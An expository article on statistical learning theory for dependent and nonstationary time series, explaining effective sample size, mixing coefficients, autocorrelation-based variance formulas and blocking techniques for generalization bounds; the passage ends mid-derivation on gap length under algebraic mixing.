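# Effective sample size and learning guarantees for dependent and nonstationary time series

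## What does dependence do to a sample?

A time series is a sequence of observations taken in order, such as daily temperatures, interest rates or the readings of a heart monitor. Neighbouring values usually resemble one another, but most theorems in statistical learning theory assume independent observations. These theorems bound how badly a predictor fitted to a finite sample can do on new data. As recently as 1997, the control theorist Mathukumalli Vidyasagar named their extension to dependent data as a major open problem. Researchers have since extended many of them, though the extended versions usually require more observations for the same guarantee.

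The length of a dependent series, its nominal sample size n, overstates how much information the series contains. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011) explain in *Generalization error bounds for stationary autoregressive models* that someone who knows the past can partly predict the next value, so observing that value adds less information than an independent draw would. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same accuracy, or the same bound, for a stated quantity. Deflation is the factor by which the effective sample size is smaller than n. The quantity has to be stated because dependent data have no unique effective sample size, as Gahtan and Bronstein (2025) note in *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks*.

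A series of 1,000 values can be made by flipping a fair coin 1,000 times and recording each result as 0 or 1, or by flipping it once and copying the result 1,000 times. Each value has the same distribution either way, but the average is very likely to be close to 1/2 in the first series and is always 0 or 1 in the second.

Hoeffding's inequality governs the first average. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives it for sums; dividing by n turns it into a statement about averages. If X₁, …, Xₙ are independent, all lie between a and b, and share the mean μ, then for any ε > 0 their average X̄ satisfies

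P(|X̄ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε² / (b − a)²).

With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2e⁻⁵, about 0.013, so the average of the independent flips lands within 0.05 of one half at least 98.6% of the time. The average of the copied flip is either 0 or 1, so it always misses one half by 0.5 and the inequality fails. The proof breaks where it factors the expected exponential of the sum into a product of n expectations, one per observation, because that step requires independence. The copied series has the accuracy of a single flip, so for estimating the coin's mean its effective sample size is 1 and its deflation is 1,000.

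### Processes and their long-run averages

A process, such as "flip once, then copy", is the random mechanism that generates a series. The series is one of the paths the process could have produced. Observations are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when each is a separate draw from the same distribution, as the fresh flips are.

A process is stationary if, for every t, m and shift k, its values at times t to t + m have the same joint distribution as those at times t + k to t + m + k. The copied coin is stationary because any window of it is all zeros or all ones with equal odds. A series with a rising trend is not stationary, and such drift needs separate treatment.

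A stationary process is ergodic if long-run averages along one path converge to the population mean. A series that alternates between 0 and 1, with its first value chosen by a coin flip, is ergodic because its average tends to one half from either start. The copied coin is stationary but not ergodic. Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, describe it as an equal mixture of two processes, one that yields only zeros and one that yields only ones. A single path comes from only one of these processes, however long it is.

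In a Markov chain, the next value depends on the past only through the present value. One example is a "sticky coin", which repeats its last value with probability s at each step and otherwise takes the value of a fresh fair flip. Setting s = 0 gives independent flips, and s = 1 gives the copied coin. After k steps, the chance of seeing a 1 differs from one half by ½sᵏ, whatever the starting value. The mixing time is the number of steps until the starting state has little effect on the chain's distribution. By a common convention, this means that the probability of any event is within 1/4 of its long-run value. The sticky coin's mixing time is then 7 steps at s = 0.9 and 69 steps at s = 0.99.

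### What a learner tries to make small

A predictor class H is the set of rules the learner can choose from, such as all linear functions of the last five values. To get training examples from one series, Gahtan and Bronstein slide a window of q values along it and pair each window with the value that follows. A series of length N gives N − q examples, which overlap heavily. Zₜ is the example at time t, n is the number of examples, and ℓ(h, Zₜ) is the loss of predictor h on Zₜ, for instance 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one.

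The empirical risk R̂(h) is the average loss of h over the n training examples. The population risk R(h) is its expected loss on a fresh draw from the stationary distribution. The generalization gap is R(h) − R̂(h). If the learner returns the predictor ĥ, its excess risk is R(ĥ) minus the lowest population risk in H. The gap for ĥ can be small even when its excess risk is large. In that case, R̂(ĥ) is an accurate estimate of R(ĥ), but H contains a predictor with much lower population risk.

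Conditional risk is the expected loss on the next observation given the observed past, E[ℓ(h, Zₙ₊₁) | Z₁, …, Zₙ]. For i.i.d. data it equals the population risk, because the next draw is independent of the past. With dependent data the two can differ greatly. For the sticky coin at s = 0.9, always predicting 1 has a population risk of 0.5, but its conditional risk is 0.05 if the last value was a 1.

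A forecaster may therefore care more about conditional risk, because the forecast concerns the continuation of the observed series rather than a newly drawn one. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes*, call error conditioned on the sample the most realistic setting for time series prediction. They add that all the earlier machine learning studies they knew of assumed test points independent of the training sample. Zimin and Lampert (2015), in *Conditional Risk Minimization for Stochastic Processes*, give the example of a self-driving car that must detect pedestrians. A classifier suited to the car's current conditions is better than one that works well on average over all conditions.

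Zimin and Lampert also ran a simulation in which a hidden Markov chain with four states generated the data, and each state had its own rule for labelling points in a square. Across 100 random chains, they trained linear classifiers on 5,000 examples, giving more weight to examples whose recent history resembled the present. These classifiers consistently beat ordinary empirical risk minimization, which picks the predictor with the lowest unweighted training loss. The simulation was designed to make the two risks differ, so it shows that the difference can matter but doesn't show how often it does.

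Part of the difference also depends on the predictor's inputs. "Repeat the last value" is a single fixed rule with a *population* risk of 0.05 on the sticky coin. A class rich enough to use the relevant history can recover much of the benefit without changing the target.

Shalizi and Kontorovich argue against conditional risk as the goal because it changes with every new observation, making it "a perpetually moving target". To pursue it properly, a learner would also have to work out the whole predictive structure of the process. They prefer the long-run average loss along the path that supplied the training data. For an ergodic process, this is the population risk. For the copied coin, it is the risk on either the all-zeros or the all-ones path, and the learner can tell which path it is on from a single observation.

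### From one average to a whole class

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a single predictor fixed before looking at the data, with each loss as an Xₜ and the empirical risk as their average. But a learner searches H for the predictor with the lowest empirical risk, and this search favours predictors that happen to do well on this particular sample. The chosen predictor's training error therefore underestimates its risk, on average. A uniform bound addresses this by limiting the generalization gap of every predictor in H at once.

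For a finite class of N predictors, the probability that at least one has a gap of ε or more between its average loss on the sample and its expected loss is at most N times the bound for a single predictor. With 1,000 independent examples, losses between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap by about 0.043 for one predictor. For 1,000 predictors together, the bound grows to about 0.073. The increase is the complexity term, which here comes from the logarithm of N.

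Infinite classes need another measure of size. The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can separate some set of three points in all eight ways but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. Rademacher complexity asks instead how well the class can fit noise. Attach an independent random sign σₜ, +1 or −1, to each example, find the function in the class that correlates best with the signs, and average over the draws:

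ℜₙ(F) = (2/n) E[ sup over f in F of |Σₜ σₜ f(Zₜ)| ].

Here F contains the loss functions of the predictors in H. For i.i.d. data and losses between 0 and M, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + ℜₙ(F) + M √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

If the class can fit pure noise, the middle term is large and a low training error is only weak evidence of a low population risk. A two-sided version of the bound also controls excess risk. If every empirical risk is within ε of its population risk, the predictor with the lowest empirical risk has a population risk within 2ε of the best in the class, because the empirical risk can be up to ε too low for the chosen predictor and up to ε too high for the best one.

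Dependence undermines both added terms. Mohri and Rostamizadeh point out in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes* that the standard proof needs i.i.d. data twice, once to show that the largest gap stays near its expectation and once to bound that expectation by the complexity. In the extreme case of the copied coin, a predictor that gets the one distinct example right has zero empirical risk on all 1,000 copies, regardless of how it performs on other examples.

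### Measuring dependence

Most processes fall between the fresh flips and the copied one, and mixing coefficients say where. They measure how far events k steps apart are from independent. Let A be an event about the values up to time t, with positive probability, and B an event about the values from time t + k onward. For a stationary process the choice of t makes no difference. The three coefficients used most are

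α(k) = sup over A, B of |P(A ∩ B) − P(A)P(B)|

β(k) = E[ sup over B of |P(B | past) − P(B)| ]

φ(k) = sup over A, B of |P(B | A) − P(B)|.

Alpha is the largest error from treating a past event and a future event as independent, over all such pairs. Beta measures how much knowing the whole past shifts the probabilities of future events, on average over pasts. Phi measures the same shift for the worst past instead of the average one. A machine that jams very rarely but stays jammed for a long time can have a small beta and a large phi, because a jam changes the forecast completely but hardly ever happens.

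A process is α-, β- or φ-mixing when the corresponding coefficient goes to zero as k grows. *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions. A Survey and Some Open Questions* (Bradley, 2005) gives the inequalities 2α(k) ≤ β(k) ≤ φ(k), so φ-mixing implies β-mixing, which implies α-mixing. Neither converse holds. "Strong mixing", in the singular, means α-mixing, although it is the weakest of the three conditions. Learning theory mostly uses β-mixing because a small β(k) lets a proof replace well-separated blocks of the series with independent copies and bound the resulting error.

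For the sticky coin, α(k) = ¼sᵏ, while β(k) and φ(k) both equal ½sᵏ. For a fixed predictor and losses between 0 and 1, β(k) also bounds the average difference between conditional and population risk k steps ahead. At s = 0.9 and k = 1, this bound is 0.45, equal to the difference between the 0.5 and the 0.05 above. The two risks are nearly equal for forecasts far enough ahead.

| Series | Ergodic | β(k) | Average of 1,000 values |
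|---|---|---|---|
| Independent flips | yes | 0 | close to 1/2 |
| Sticky coin, s = 0.9 | yes | ½ · 0.9ᵏ | close to 1/2, but less reliably |
| Alternating 0, 1, 0, 1 | yes | 1/2 for every k | exactly 1/2 |
| One flip, copied | no | 1/2 for every k | 0 or 1 |

In the last two rows, the alternating series and the copied flip have the same beta coefficients, yet the average is perfect for the alternating series and useless for the copied flip. Mixing is a sufficient condition used in the proofs. When it fails, the proofs no longer apply, but the average may still be accurate.

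How fast the coefficients fall matters as much as whether they fall. Decay is geometric (or exponential) when β(k) ≤ c₁e^(−c₂k) for positive constants c₁ and c₂, and algebraic (or polynomial) when β(k) ≤ c/kʳ for positive constants c and r. The sticky coin's coefficients at s = 0.9 decay geometrically, falling below 0.001 after 59 steps and below 0.000001 after 125. If β(k) = 1/(2k), reaching those levels takes 500 and 500,000 steps. A proof that relies on nearly independent pieces must leave gaps of about that length between them, so when decay is slow, the gaps can take up most of the series.

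Geometric decay is common in textbook models. According to Bradley, it occurs in every stationary finite-state Markov chain that can reach all its states and does not cycle. Zimin and Lampert report that it also occurs in many hidden Markov models and autoregressive moving average processes, but they cite certain diffusions (continuous random motions) for which the known guarantee is only polynomial decay.

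### Noise that the past cannot predict

A series can be strongly dependent while its errors behave almost as if they were independent. Suppose Yₜ = f(Xₜ) + Wₜ, where Xₜ is the input, f the true conditional mean and Wₜ the error. The errors are martingale difference noise if E[Wₜ | everything observed before Wₜ, including Xₜ] = 0. The past can then affect the size of the errors, as when a market has calm and turbulent spells, but not their mean.

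Dependence in the inputs and dependence in the errors need to be treated separately, and the autoregressive model that McDonald and colleagues study is a standard case. Each value is a weighted sum of the last p values plus a new shock that is independent of all earlier values. The values can stay correlated for a long time, but earlier values don't help predict the shocks. When errors are unpredictable in this way and lie between fixed limits −c and c, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives the same bound for their sum that Hoeffding's inequality gives for independent errors.

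The amount of information a dependent series holds is separate from whether its past informs its future. The 1,000 independent flips hold 1,000 observations' worth of information about the coin, but none of it helps anyone guess the next flip. The copied flip holds only one observation's worth, yet it determines every later value. Measuring information requires rates, derived from mixing coefficients or from autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. Learning can sometimes be proved possible without any rate. Terrence Adams and Andrew Nobel proved in 2010 that for any ergodic process and any class of finite VC dimension, empirical averages converge uniformly to their expectations. The convergence may be arbitrarily slow, as Shalizi's annotated bibliography *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data* (2009) notes, so the theorem guarantees eventual success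 but gives no effective sample size for any particular n.

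## How is effective sample size defined from autocorrelation?

The oldest definition of effective sample size is based on the variance of the average. The average of n independent observations with variance σ² has variance σ²/n. If the average of a dependent series has variance v, its effective sample size n_eff is the number for which σ²/n_eff = v. Calculating v requires the autocorrelations of the series but not its mixing coefficients.

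### The variance of a correlated average

Let X₁, …, Xₙ come from a stationary process with variance σ², and let ρₖ be the correlation between values k steps apart. The variance of their average adds up the covariances of all ordered pairs, including each observation paired with itself:

Var(X̄) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ).

Of the n² terms, n pair an observation with itself, and each of these equals σ². For every k from 1 to n − 1, another 2(n − k) terms pair observations k steps apart, and each equals σ²ρₖ. Collecting them gives

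Var(X̄) = (σ²/n) [1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/n) ρₖ],

n_eff = n / [1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/n) ρₖ],

with both sums running from k = 1 to n − 1. The bracket is the deflation: 1 for independent flips, and n for the copied flip, whose ρₖ all equal 1. The sticky coin at s = 0.9 has ρₖ = 0.9ᵏ, so 1,000 of its values are worth about 53 independent flips. Their average has a standard deviation of about 0.07, against 0.016 for fresh flips.

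When the autocorrelations become negligible long before lag n, the factor (1 − k/n) is close to 1 at the lags that contribute to the sum. The bracket is then close to the integrated autocorrelation time, τ = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …), and n_eff ≈ n/τ. The product σ²τ is the long-run variance, which Mikusheva (2007), in *Limit Theorems, OLS, and HAC*, derives as the limit of n·Var(X̄). These formulas apply to an equally weighted average. *Direct comparisons of European primary and secondary frequency standards via satellite techniques* (2019) cautions that interpreting the variance factor as a number of observations can mislead when the weights are unequal.

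In *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data*, Zięba (2010) traces the variance formula to a 1935 paper by Julius Bartels on geophysical records. G. V. Bayley and J. M. Hammersley discussed the effective number of observations at length in 1946, although their approximate version of the formula contained a factor-of-two error. Researchers in several fields, especially meteorology, then introduced the same quantity largely independently, under about ten different names.

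Zięba also shows that as an instrument samples a continuous signal faster and faster over a fixed time, the number of readings grows without limit, but n_eff levels off. For a signal recorded for 286 seconds, whose autocorrelation falls by a factor of e every 0.239 seconds, n_eff levels off at about 600.

Effective sample size is now a standard measure in Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method for computing averages over distributions that are too complicated to sample directly. The method runs a Markov chain whose stationary distribution is the target distribution and averages along the chain's path. Geyer (1992), in *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, estimated the error of these averages from the chain's autocovariances. Sokal (1994), in *Monte Carlo Methods for the Self-Avoiding Walk*, gave the number of "effectively independent samples" in a run of length n as n/2τ.

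The 2 appears because Sokal's τ is half the one defined above. He included the factor of ½ so that τ would roughly match the number of steps over which the autocorrelation falls by a factor of e. For ρₖ = 0.8ᵏ, τ is 4.5 and the number of steps is 4.48. *AGB Atmospheres in Binary Environments* (2026), on simulated giant stars, and *Lunar regolith effects on low-frequency antennas for Dark Ages 21-cm measurements* (2026) both define τ without the ½. Anyone who takes τ from one source and the formula for n_eff from another can therefore get an n_eff that is off by a factor of two.

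### One series, three answers

Gahtan and Bronstein discuss a case with about 18,000 examples and a lag-one correlation of 0.8. A simple process with that correlation is the Gaussian first-order autoregressive, or AR(1), series

Xₜ = 0.8 Xₜ₋₁ + Wₜ,

where the shocks Wₜ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Its stationary variance is 1/(1 − 0.8²), about 2.78, and its autocorrelations are ρₖ = 0.8ᵏ. Take n = 18,000.

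For the **mean**, the autocorrelations add up to 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4, so τ = 9. In general τ = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) for an AR(1) series with lag-one correlation ρ, and

n_eff ≈ n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) = 2,000.

An analyst who treated the values as independent would report a 95% confidence interval one third as wide as it should be. That interval would contain the true mean only about 49% of the time.

The **second moment**, E[Xₜ²], is the mean of a different series, the squares. For jointly normal variables with mean zero, the correlation between two squares is the square of the original correlation, so ρₖ² replaces ρₖ in the sum:

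n_eff ≈ n(1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²) ≈ 3,950.

The autocorrelation of the squares decays faster than that of the values, because 0.64ᵏ falls faster than 0.8ᵏ. Zięba gives nearly the same expression for the precision of a sample variance, and the calculation carries over to the correlation between two series. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) gives an example with two independent AR(1) series, each with lag-one autocorrelation 0.9. Estimating the correlation between them takes (1 + 0.81)/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 9.53 times as many observations as it would take with serially independent data for the same precision.

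The third target is the **coefficient** 0.8 itself, estimated by least squares. Writing a for the true coefficient and â for the estimate, the error is

â − a = Σₜ Xₜ₋₁Wₜ / Σₜ Xₜ₋₁².

The numerator is a sum of uncorrelated products. For s < t, the product Xₛ₋₁Wₛ · Xₜ₋₁Wₜ has expectation zero because the shock Wₜ has mean zero given the other factors. The variance of the numerator is therefore n times the variance of one product, as if the observations were independent. The lecture notes *Time Series Econometrics, Part 4* show that √n(â − a) tends to a normal distribution with variance 1 − a². A regression on 18,000 independent regressor values with the same variance, 2.78, and the same noise has this limiting variance too, so n_eff = 18,000 and the deflation is 1. This is a large-sample result, and the error at a particular n needs separate bounds.

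These 18,000 values would count as 50,000 if the independent regressors used for comparison had variance 1 instead of 2.78. *Time Series Econometrics, Part 4* explains that the estimate becomes more precise as a approaches 1 or −1, because the regressor then varies more relative to the noise.

Effective sample size therefore depends on both the series and the quantity being estimated. In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) warn that a dependent sample is equivalent to an independent one of size n_eff only for estimating the mean, although the name suggests a more general equivalence. For the median, they calculate a separate effective sample size from a series that records whether each value lies below the median. For the AR(1) series, this gives about 2,800.

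Empirical risk is an average of losses, so its effective sample size also depends on the autocorrelation of what is averaged, and the autocorrelation of the losses differs between predictors on the same data. Under squared loss, the rule "predict 0.8 times the last value" has loss Wₜ² on the AR(1) series. These losses are independent, so n_eff is 18,000. The rule "always predict 0" has loss Xₜ², with n_eff about 3,950. Both rules are linear functions of the last value, so even this small class of predictors has no single effective sample size.

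Zaytsev, Koldasbayeva and Serov (2026), in *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling*, find a related pattern when estimating a predictor's risk from autocorrelated inputs. They assume that label noise is independent given the inputs, so the error from noise shrinks with the full n, while the error from revisiting similar inputs shrinks only with n_eff. The gap between n and n_eff depends on how smoothly the expected loss varies with the input. For a single input with lag-one correlation 0.8, their Gaussian-process model gives a very smooth loss nearly the same correlation. If the loss varies over a distance of half the input's standard deviation, its correlation is about 0.43. A rougher loss therefore has a larger effective sample size, but Zaytsev and colleagues note that it is also a more complex function to control, so roughness is no advantage overall.

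### What counts for a fitted parameter

The coefficient example follows a general rule about the score. The score of an observation is the derivative of its loss with respect to the parameter, evaluated at the parameter's true or best-fitting value. For least squares it is, up to a constant, the residual times the regressor. With regressor xₜ and error uₜ, Stock (2015), in *Heteroskedasticity- and Autocorrelation-Robust Inference*, derives the large-sample variance of the estimated coefficient as Ω/(nQ²). Here Q = E[xₜ²], and Ω is the long-run variance of the score:

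Ω = Σⱼ Cov(xₜuₜ, xₜ₋ⱼuₜ₋ⱼ), summed over all j from −∞ to ∞.

If the pairs (xₜ, uₜ) were independent over time, only the j = 0 term, Γ₀, would remain in Ω. The effective sample size is therefore n_eff = nΓ₀/Ω. Autocorrelation in the regressors or the errors affects it only through the product xₜuₜ.

Suppose the regressor has mean zero and autocorrelations aᵏ, and the errors are independent of it with autocorrelations bᵏ. The scores then have autocorrelations (ab)ᵏ, and

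n_eff ≈ n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab).

There is no loss if either the regressor (a = 0) or the errors (b = 0) have no autocorrelation, however persistent the other is. When a and b both equal 0.8, 18,000 observations are worth about 3,950. A constant regressor corresponds to a = 1, and the regression then just estimates a mean, so with b = 0.8 the effective sample size is again 2,000.

Correlated errors can arise from the way an analyst sets up the problem. Stock's example is predicting asset returns over several periods from a variable such as the dividend yield. If an analyst forecasts the next twelve months' return every month, consecutive outcomes share eleven months of shocks. Even if monthly returns are unpredictable, the errors then have autocorrelation 1 − k/12 at lag k up to 12. With a predictor that barely changes over a year, the factor that deflates the effective sample size approaches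 12, so forty years of monthly data carry little more information about the coefficient than forty separate years. Leaving a relevant past value out of a regression can also produce correlated errors, because the omitted value makes the errors predictable.

### More than n, and far less than n

Negative autocorrelations reduce the sum, so n_eff can exceed n. If the AR(1) coefficient is −0.8 instead of 0.8, a value above the mean tends to be followed by one below it, and their deviations partly cancel in the average.

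| Target, n = 18,000 | Coefficient 0.8 | Coefficient −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2,000 | 162,000 |
| Second moment | 3,950 | 3,950 |
| Coefficient, by least squares | 18,000 | 18,000 |

The gain applies only to the mean, since squaring removes the sign of the correlation. Vehtari and colleagues observed a similar pattern in Markov chain Monte Carlo, where the sampler in the statistical software Stan often achieves an n_eff above n for the mean of a nearly normal distribution but is unlikely to do so for both the mean and the variance at once.

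The most extreme cases are series constructed so that their values cancel when summed. Zięba takes the differences between neighbouring values of an uncorrelated series, which have ρ₁ = −1/2 and no autocorrelation at longer lags. Almost everything cancels in their sum, so n_eff is n². The factor (1 − k/n) is essential here, because without it the denominator would be zero. For the alternating series 0, 1, 0, 1, the average over any even number of values has no variance, so n_eff is infinite.

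In the AR(1) series the autocorrelations have a finite sum, so n_eff is a fixed fraction of n once n is large. Under long memory the autocorrelations fall so slowly that their sum diverges. If ρₖ behaves like c/kᵃ with c > 0 and 0 < a < 1, the sum in the denominator grows like n¹⁻ᵃ, and n_eff grows only like nᵃ. If ρₖ = 1/√(1 + k), for example, a series of 10,000 values is equivalent to about 38 independent ones and a series of a million to about 376, so a hundred times as much data gives only about ten times as much information about the mean. Sokal describes such power-law autocorrelations in simulations of physical systems at a critical point, on the verge of changing phase.

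Strong dependence of this kind can leave too little information for any test. *SiZer for time series* (2007) presents a method for telling real trends from noise that does not test wherever the effective sample size is below 5. Strong positive correlation leaves more of the series untested.

However, a series with long memory for estimating the mean may not have it for estimating other quantities. If a Gaussian series has autocorrelations ρₖ = (1 + k)^(−3/4), its squares have autocorrelations (1 + k)^(−3/2), which have a finite sum. The n_eff for the mean grows like n^(3/4), a vanishing fraction of n, while the n_eff for the second moment approaches about 24% of n.

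### Uncorrelated data can still be dependent

Autocorrelation measures only linear dependence. The ARCH model (autoregressive conditional heteroscedasticity), a standard description of calm and turbulent spells in markets, shows how much it can miss. Let

Xₜ = σₜZₜ, with σₜ² = ω + 0.5 Xₜ₋₁²,

where ω is a positive constant and the Zₜ are independent standard normal variables. A large value today raises tomorrow's variance but leaves tomorrow's mean at zero. All the autocorrelations of Xₜ are zero, so for the mean, 18,000 values have an n_eff of 18,000. The squares, however, have autocorrelations 0.5ᵏ, and for the second moment n_eff is only 6,000. An analyst who checked the autocorrelations of the raw series and found none would overstate the precision of an estimated volatility.

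Regression on the previous value is affected too, even though the true coefficient is zero and the scores Xₜ₋₁Xₜ are uncorrelated. Large regressors tend to coincide with large errors, which makes the variance of each score five times what it would be if the two were independent. Compared with a regression whose errors are independent of the regressors, the 18,000 values have an effective sample size of 3,600. Independent pairs drawn from the same joint distribution would have the same inflated variance, so compared with them the effective sample size is still 18,000. The inflation comes from the changing variance rather than serial correlation, so *Time Series Econometrics, Part 4* advises using standard errors that allow for changing variance.

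### A matched variance is not a tail bound

Matching the variance is not enough to justify replacing n with n_eff in Hoeffding's inequality to get a learning guarantee, because a dependent average can have the same variance as an independent one but a much higher chance of a very large error.

Suppose a machine records 1,000 independent coin flips with probability 0.999, and with probability 0.001 records one flip and repeats it for all 1,000 entries. Every autocorrelation is then 0.001, the deflation is about 2, and n_eff is about 500. For 500 independent flips, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the average differs from one half by 0.5 below 10⁻¹⁰⁸. The actual chance is at least 0.001, because the average of a repeated flip is always 0 or 1. This process is not ergodic, but an ergodic process with rare, very long runs of a single repeated value has the same problem.

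What the variance does justify is Chebyshev's inequality,

P(|X̄ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ σ² / (n_eff ε²),

which gives 0.002 for the machine and is correct. It is much weaker for a whole class of predictors. Take losses between 0 and 1, whose variance is at most 1/4, with n_eff = 2,000 and ε = 0.05. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the failure probability for one predictor by 0.05, while Hoeffding's inequality for 2,000 independent losses gives about 0.00009. Multiplied by 1,000 predictors, the first becomes 50, which is no bound at all, and the second about 0.09.

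An exponential bound therefore needs an assumption about the whole process, such as a mixing rate. Zaytsev and colleagues obtain such a bound by assuming geometric β-mixing, but their effective sample size is a single number only if the series is long enough for the chosen confidence level. In shorter series, it depends on the size of the deviation. The stronger guarantee can also make the effective sample size much smaller. For about 18,000 examples with a correlation of 0.8, the variance formula for the mean gives 2,000, while Gahtan and Bronstein base their learning bound on about 230 nearly independent examples.

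## How does cutting a series into blocks restore concentration bounds?

The count of about 230 comes from a method called blocking, which keeps observations separated by gaps and treats them as exactly independent. This slightly increases the failure probability, but the i.i.d. bound then applies with the number of retained observations in place of n. Yu (1994) used the method in *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences* to extend uniform bounds over classes of functions to dependent data. Mohri and Rostamizadeh credit the technique to Yu and Sergei Bernstein.

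### Replacing retained points with independent copies

Gahtan and Bronstein use the simplest version, which cuts the n examples into consecutive blocks of length d + 1 and keeps the first example of each. This leaves B = ⌊n/(d + 1)⌋ retained examples, with d skipped examples between neighbours.

The proof compares these B examples with B independent draws from the stationary distribution. It measures the gap by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The coefficient β(k) is also a total variation distance. It compares the joint distribution of the past and the future from k steps ahead with the one they would have if independent.

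Suppose the last retained example is swapped for an independent copy. All the other retained examples lie at least d + 1 steps before it, so the swap changes the probability of any event by at most β(d + 1). Swapping the second-to-last example costs at most β(d + 1) again, and so on back to the start. After B − 1 swaps all the examples are independent, and for any event E

|P(E for the retained examples) − P(E for independent copies)| ≤ (B − 1) β(d + 1).

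Equivalently, the two samples can be constructed jointly (a coupling) so that they differ with probability at most (B − 1)β(d + 1).

The event of interest is that some predictor in H has a generalization gap above ε. It depends on early and late examples jointly, which is why the proof uses β and not the weaker α. If i.i.d. theory bounds the probability of a large gap by δ, the bound for the retained examples is δ + (B − 1)β(d + 1). For losses between 0 and 1, Gahtan and Bronstein's theorem therefore states that, with probability at least 1 − δ − (B − 1)β(d + 1), every h in H satisfies

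|R(h) − R̂_B(h)| ≤ ℜ_B(F) + 3 √(ln(2/δ) / 2B).

Here R̂_B(h) is the average loss on the retained examples, and ℜ_B(F) is the Rademacher complexity for B independent examples.

The sticky coin shows how much this loosens the bound. For the average of 1,000 values at s = 0.9, where β(k) = ½ · 0.9ᵏ, 95% confidence allows a failure probability of 0.05. If 0.01 of that is assigned to the coupling, retained values must be 63 steps apart, which leaves 15 of them. Hoeffding's inequality, with the remaining 0.04, then puts the average of those 15 values within 0.36 of one half, compared with 0.043 for 1,000 independent flips. The average of all 1,000 sticky values actually lies within about 0.14 of one half 95% of the time, so the guarantee is valid but loose. The variance formula gave 53 effective flips for the same series.

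### Keeping whole blocks

A bound based on the retained examples does not cover the training error on all n examples. Gahtan and Bronstein point out that the average loss on the B retained examples could differ from the average on all n by as much as 1 − B/n, which is about 0.99 when 230 of 18,000 examples remain. Their theorem holds for every predictor in the class, including one trained on the full series, but the user has to evaluate that predictor's loss on the 230 retained examples.

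Yu's construction avoids this problem by keeping whole blocks. It cuts the series into 2μ blocks of length a, so n = 2aμ. The even-numbered blocks separate the odd-numbered ones, and vice versa. The full average is the mean of the odd-block and even-block averages, so it can differ from the expected value by more than ε only if at least one of them does. Both halves have the same distribution because the process is stationary, so the probability of such a deviation is at most twice that for the odd blocks alone.

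The proof then replaces the odd blocks with independent ones. Each new block keeps the dependence inside the original block and loses only its connection to the others. Since a block's average loss lies between 0 and 1, just as a single loss does, Hoeffding's inequality can treat the μ block averages as μ observations. For one fixed predictor,

P(|R̂(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 4 exp(−2με²) + 2(μ − 1)β(a).

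Mohri and Rostamizadeh combined this construction with Rademacher complexity. For losses between 0 and M and any δ > 2(μ − 1)β(a), with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + ℜ_μ(F) + M √(ln(2/δ′) / 2μ), where δ′ = δ − 2(μ − 1)β(a).

The training error R̂(h) now covers all n examples. The coupling uses up part of the allowed failure probability δ, and the remainder δ′ sets the width of the last term. If the blocks are too short for the dependence, δ′ is not positive and the theorem gives no bound. The complexity term is defined on μ independent single examples, because averaging over the positions within a block cannot make the class better at fitting noise. A second version of the theorem estimates the complexity from the data, using one example from each block. This version subtracts 4(μ − 1)β(a) from δ, and its last term is about three times as large.

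Even for independent data, where blocks of length 1 suffice, μ is only n/2, so the theorem recovers the i.i.d. rate but not the i.i.d. constant.

McDonald and colleagues applied the bound to 12,150 daily changes in the ten-year US Treasury rate, from 1962 to 2010. They used blocks of 7 days, giving μ = 867, and capped individual losses at 0.05. For an autoregressive model that uses only the previous value, they obtained a 95% bound of 0.0079 on the expected squared error. Predicting no change would have produced a loss that large on only three days in the whole period, so the bound is very loose.

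The bound may also be invalid. With these blocks, 95% confidence requires β(7) to be below about 0.000014. McDonald and colleagues calculated β from a fitted autoregressive model with Gaussian errors of constant variance, though they acknowledge that the variance of the real series visibly changes over time. β also measures dependence through the variance, which the fitted model leaves out, so the true β(7) could be much larger than the fitted one.

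Before either of these papers, Meir (2000), in *Nonparametric Time Series Prediction Through Adaptive Model Selection*, had used Yu's blocks for forecasting. He considered predictors that use the last q values and measured the size of the class by a covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every predictor in it to a given accuracy. If the values and predictions lie between −½ and ½, his bound on the probability that the excess risk is above ε has the form

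8 × (covering number) × exp(−με²/128) + 2μβ(a − q).

The last term contains a − q instead of a because each example includes q past values, which reach back into the gap. A longer input window can lower the best achievable risk, but it requires longer blocks. Meir's method chooses the window length and the complexity of the class together by minimizing a bound of this kind, which requires knowing how fast the process mixes. The constants are large, so even with a covering number of 1, keeping the first term below 0.01 at ε = 0.1 takes more than 85,000 blocks.

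### How long must the gap be?

A longer gap makes the retained points more nearly independent but leaves fewer of them. Write k = d + 1 for the spacing between retained points, so that B ≈ n/k, and let η be the failure probability allowed for the coupling. The best choice is the smallest k for which

(n/k) β(k) ≤ η.

Under geometric mixing, meaning β(k) ≤ c₁e^(−c₂k), a spacing of about (ln n)/c₂ is enough for large n. This gives B ≈ c₂n/ln n, so the factor lost compared with independent data grows only logarithmically in n.

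Under algebraic mixing with β(k) = k⁻ʳ, solving n/k^(1+r) = η gives

k = (n/η)^(1/(1+r)) and B = η^(1/(1+r)) · n^(r/(1+r)).

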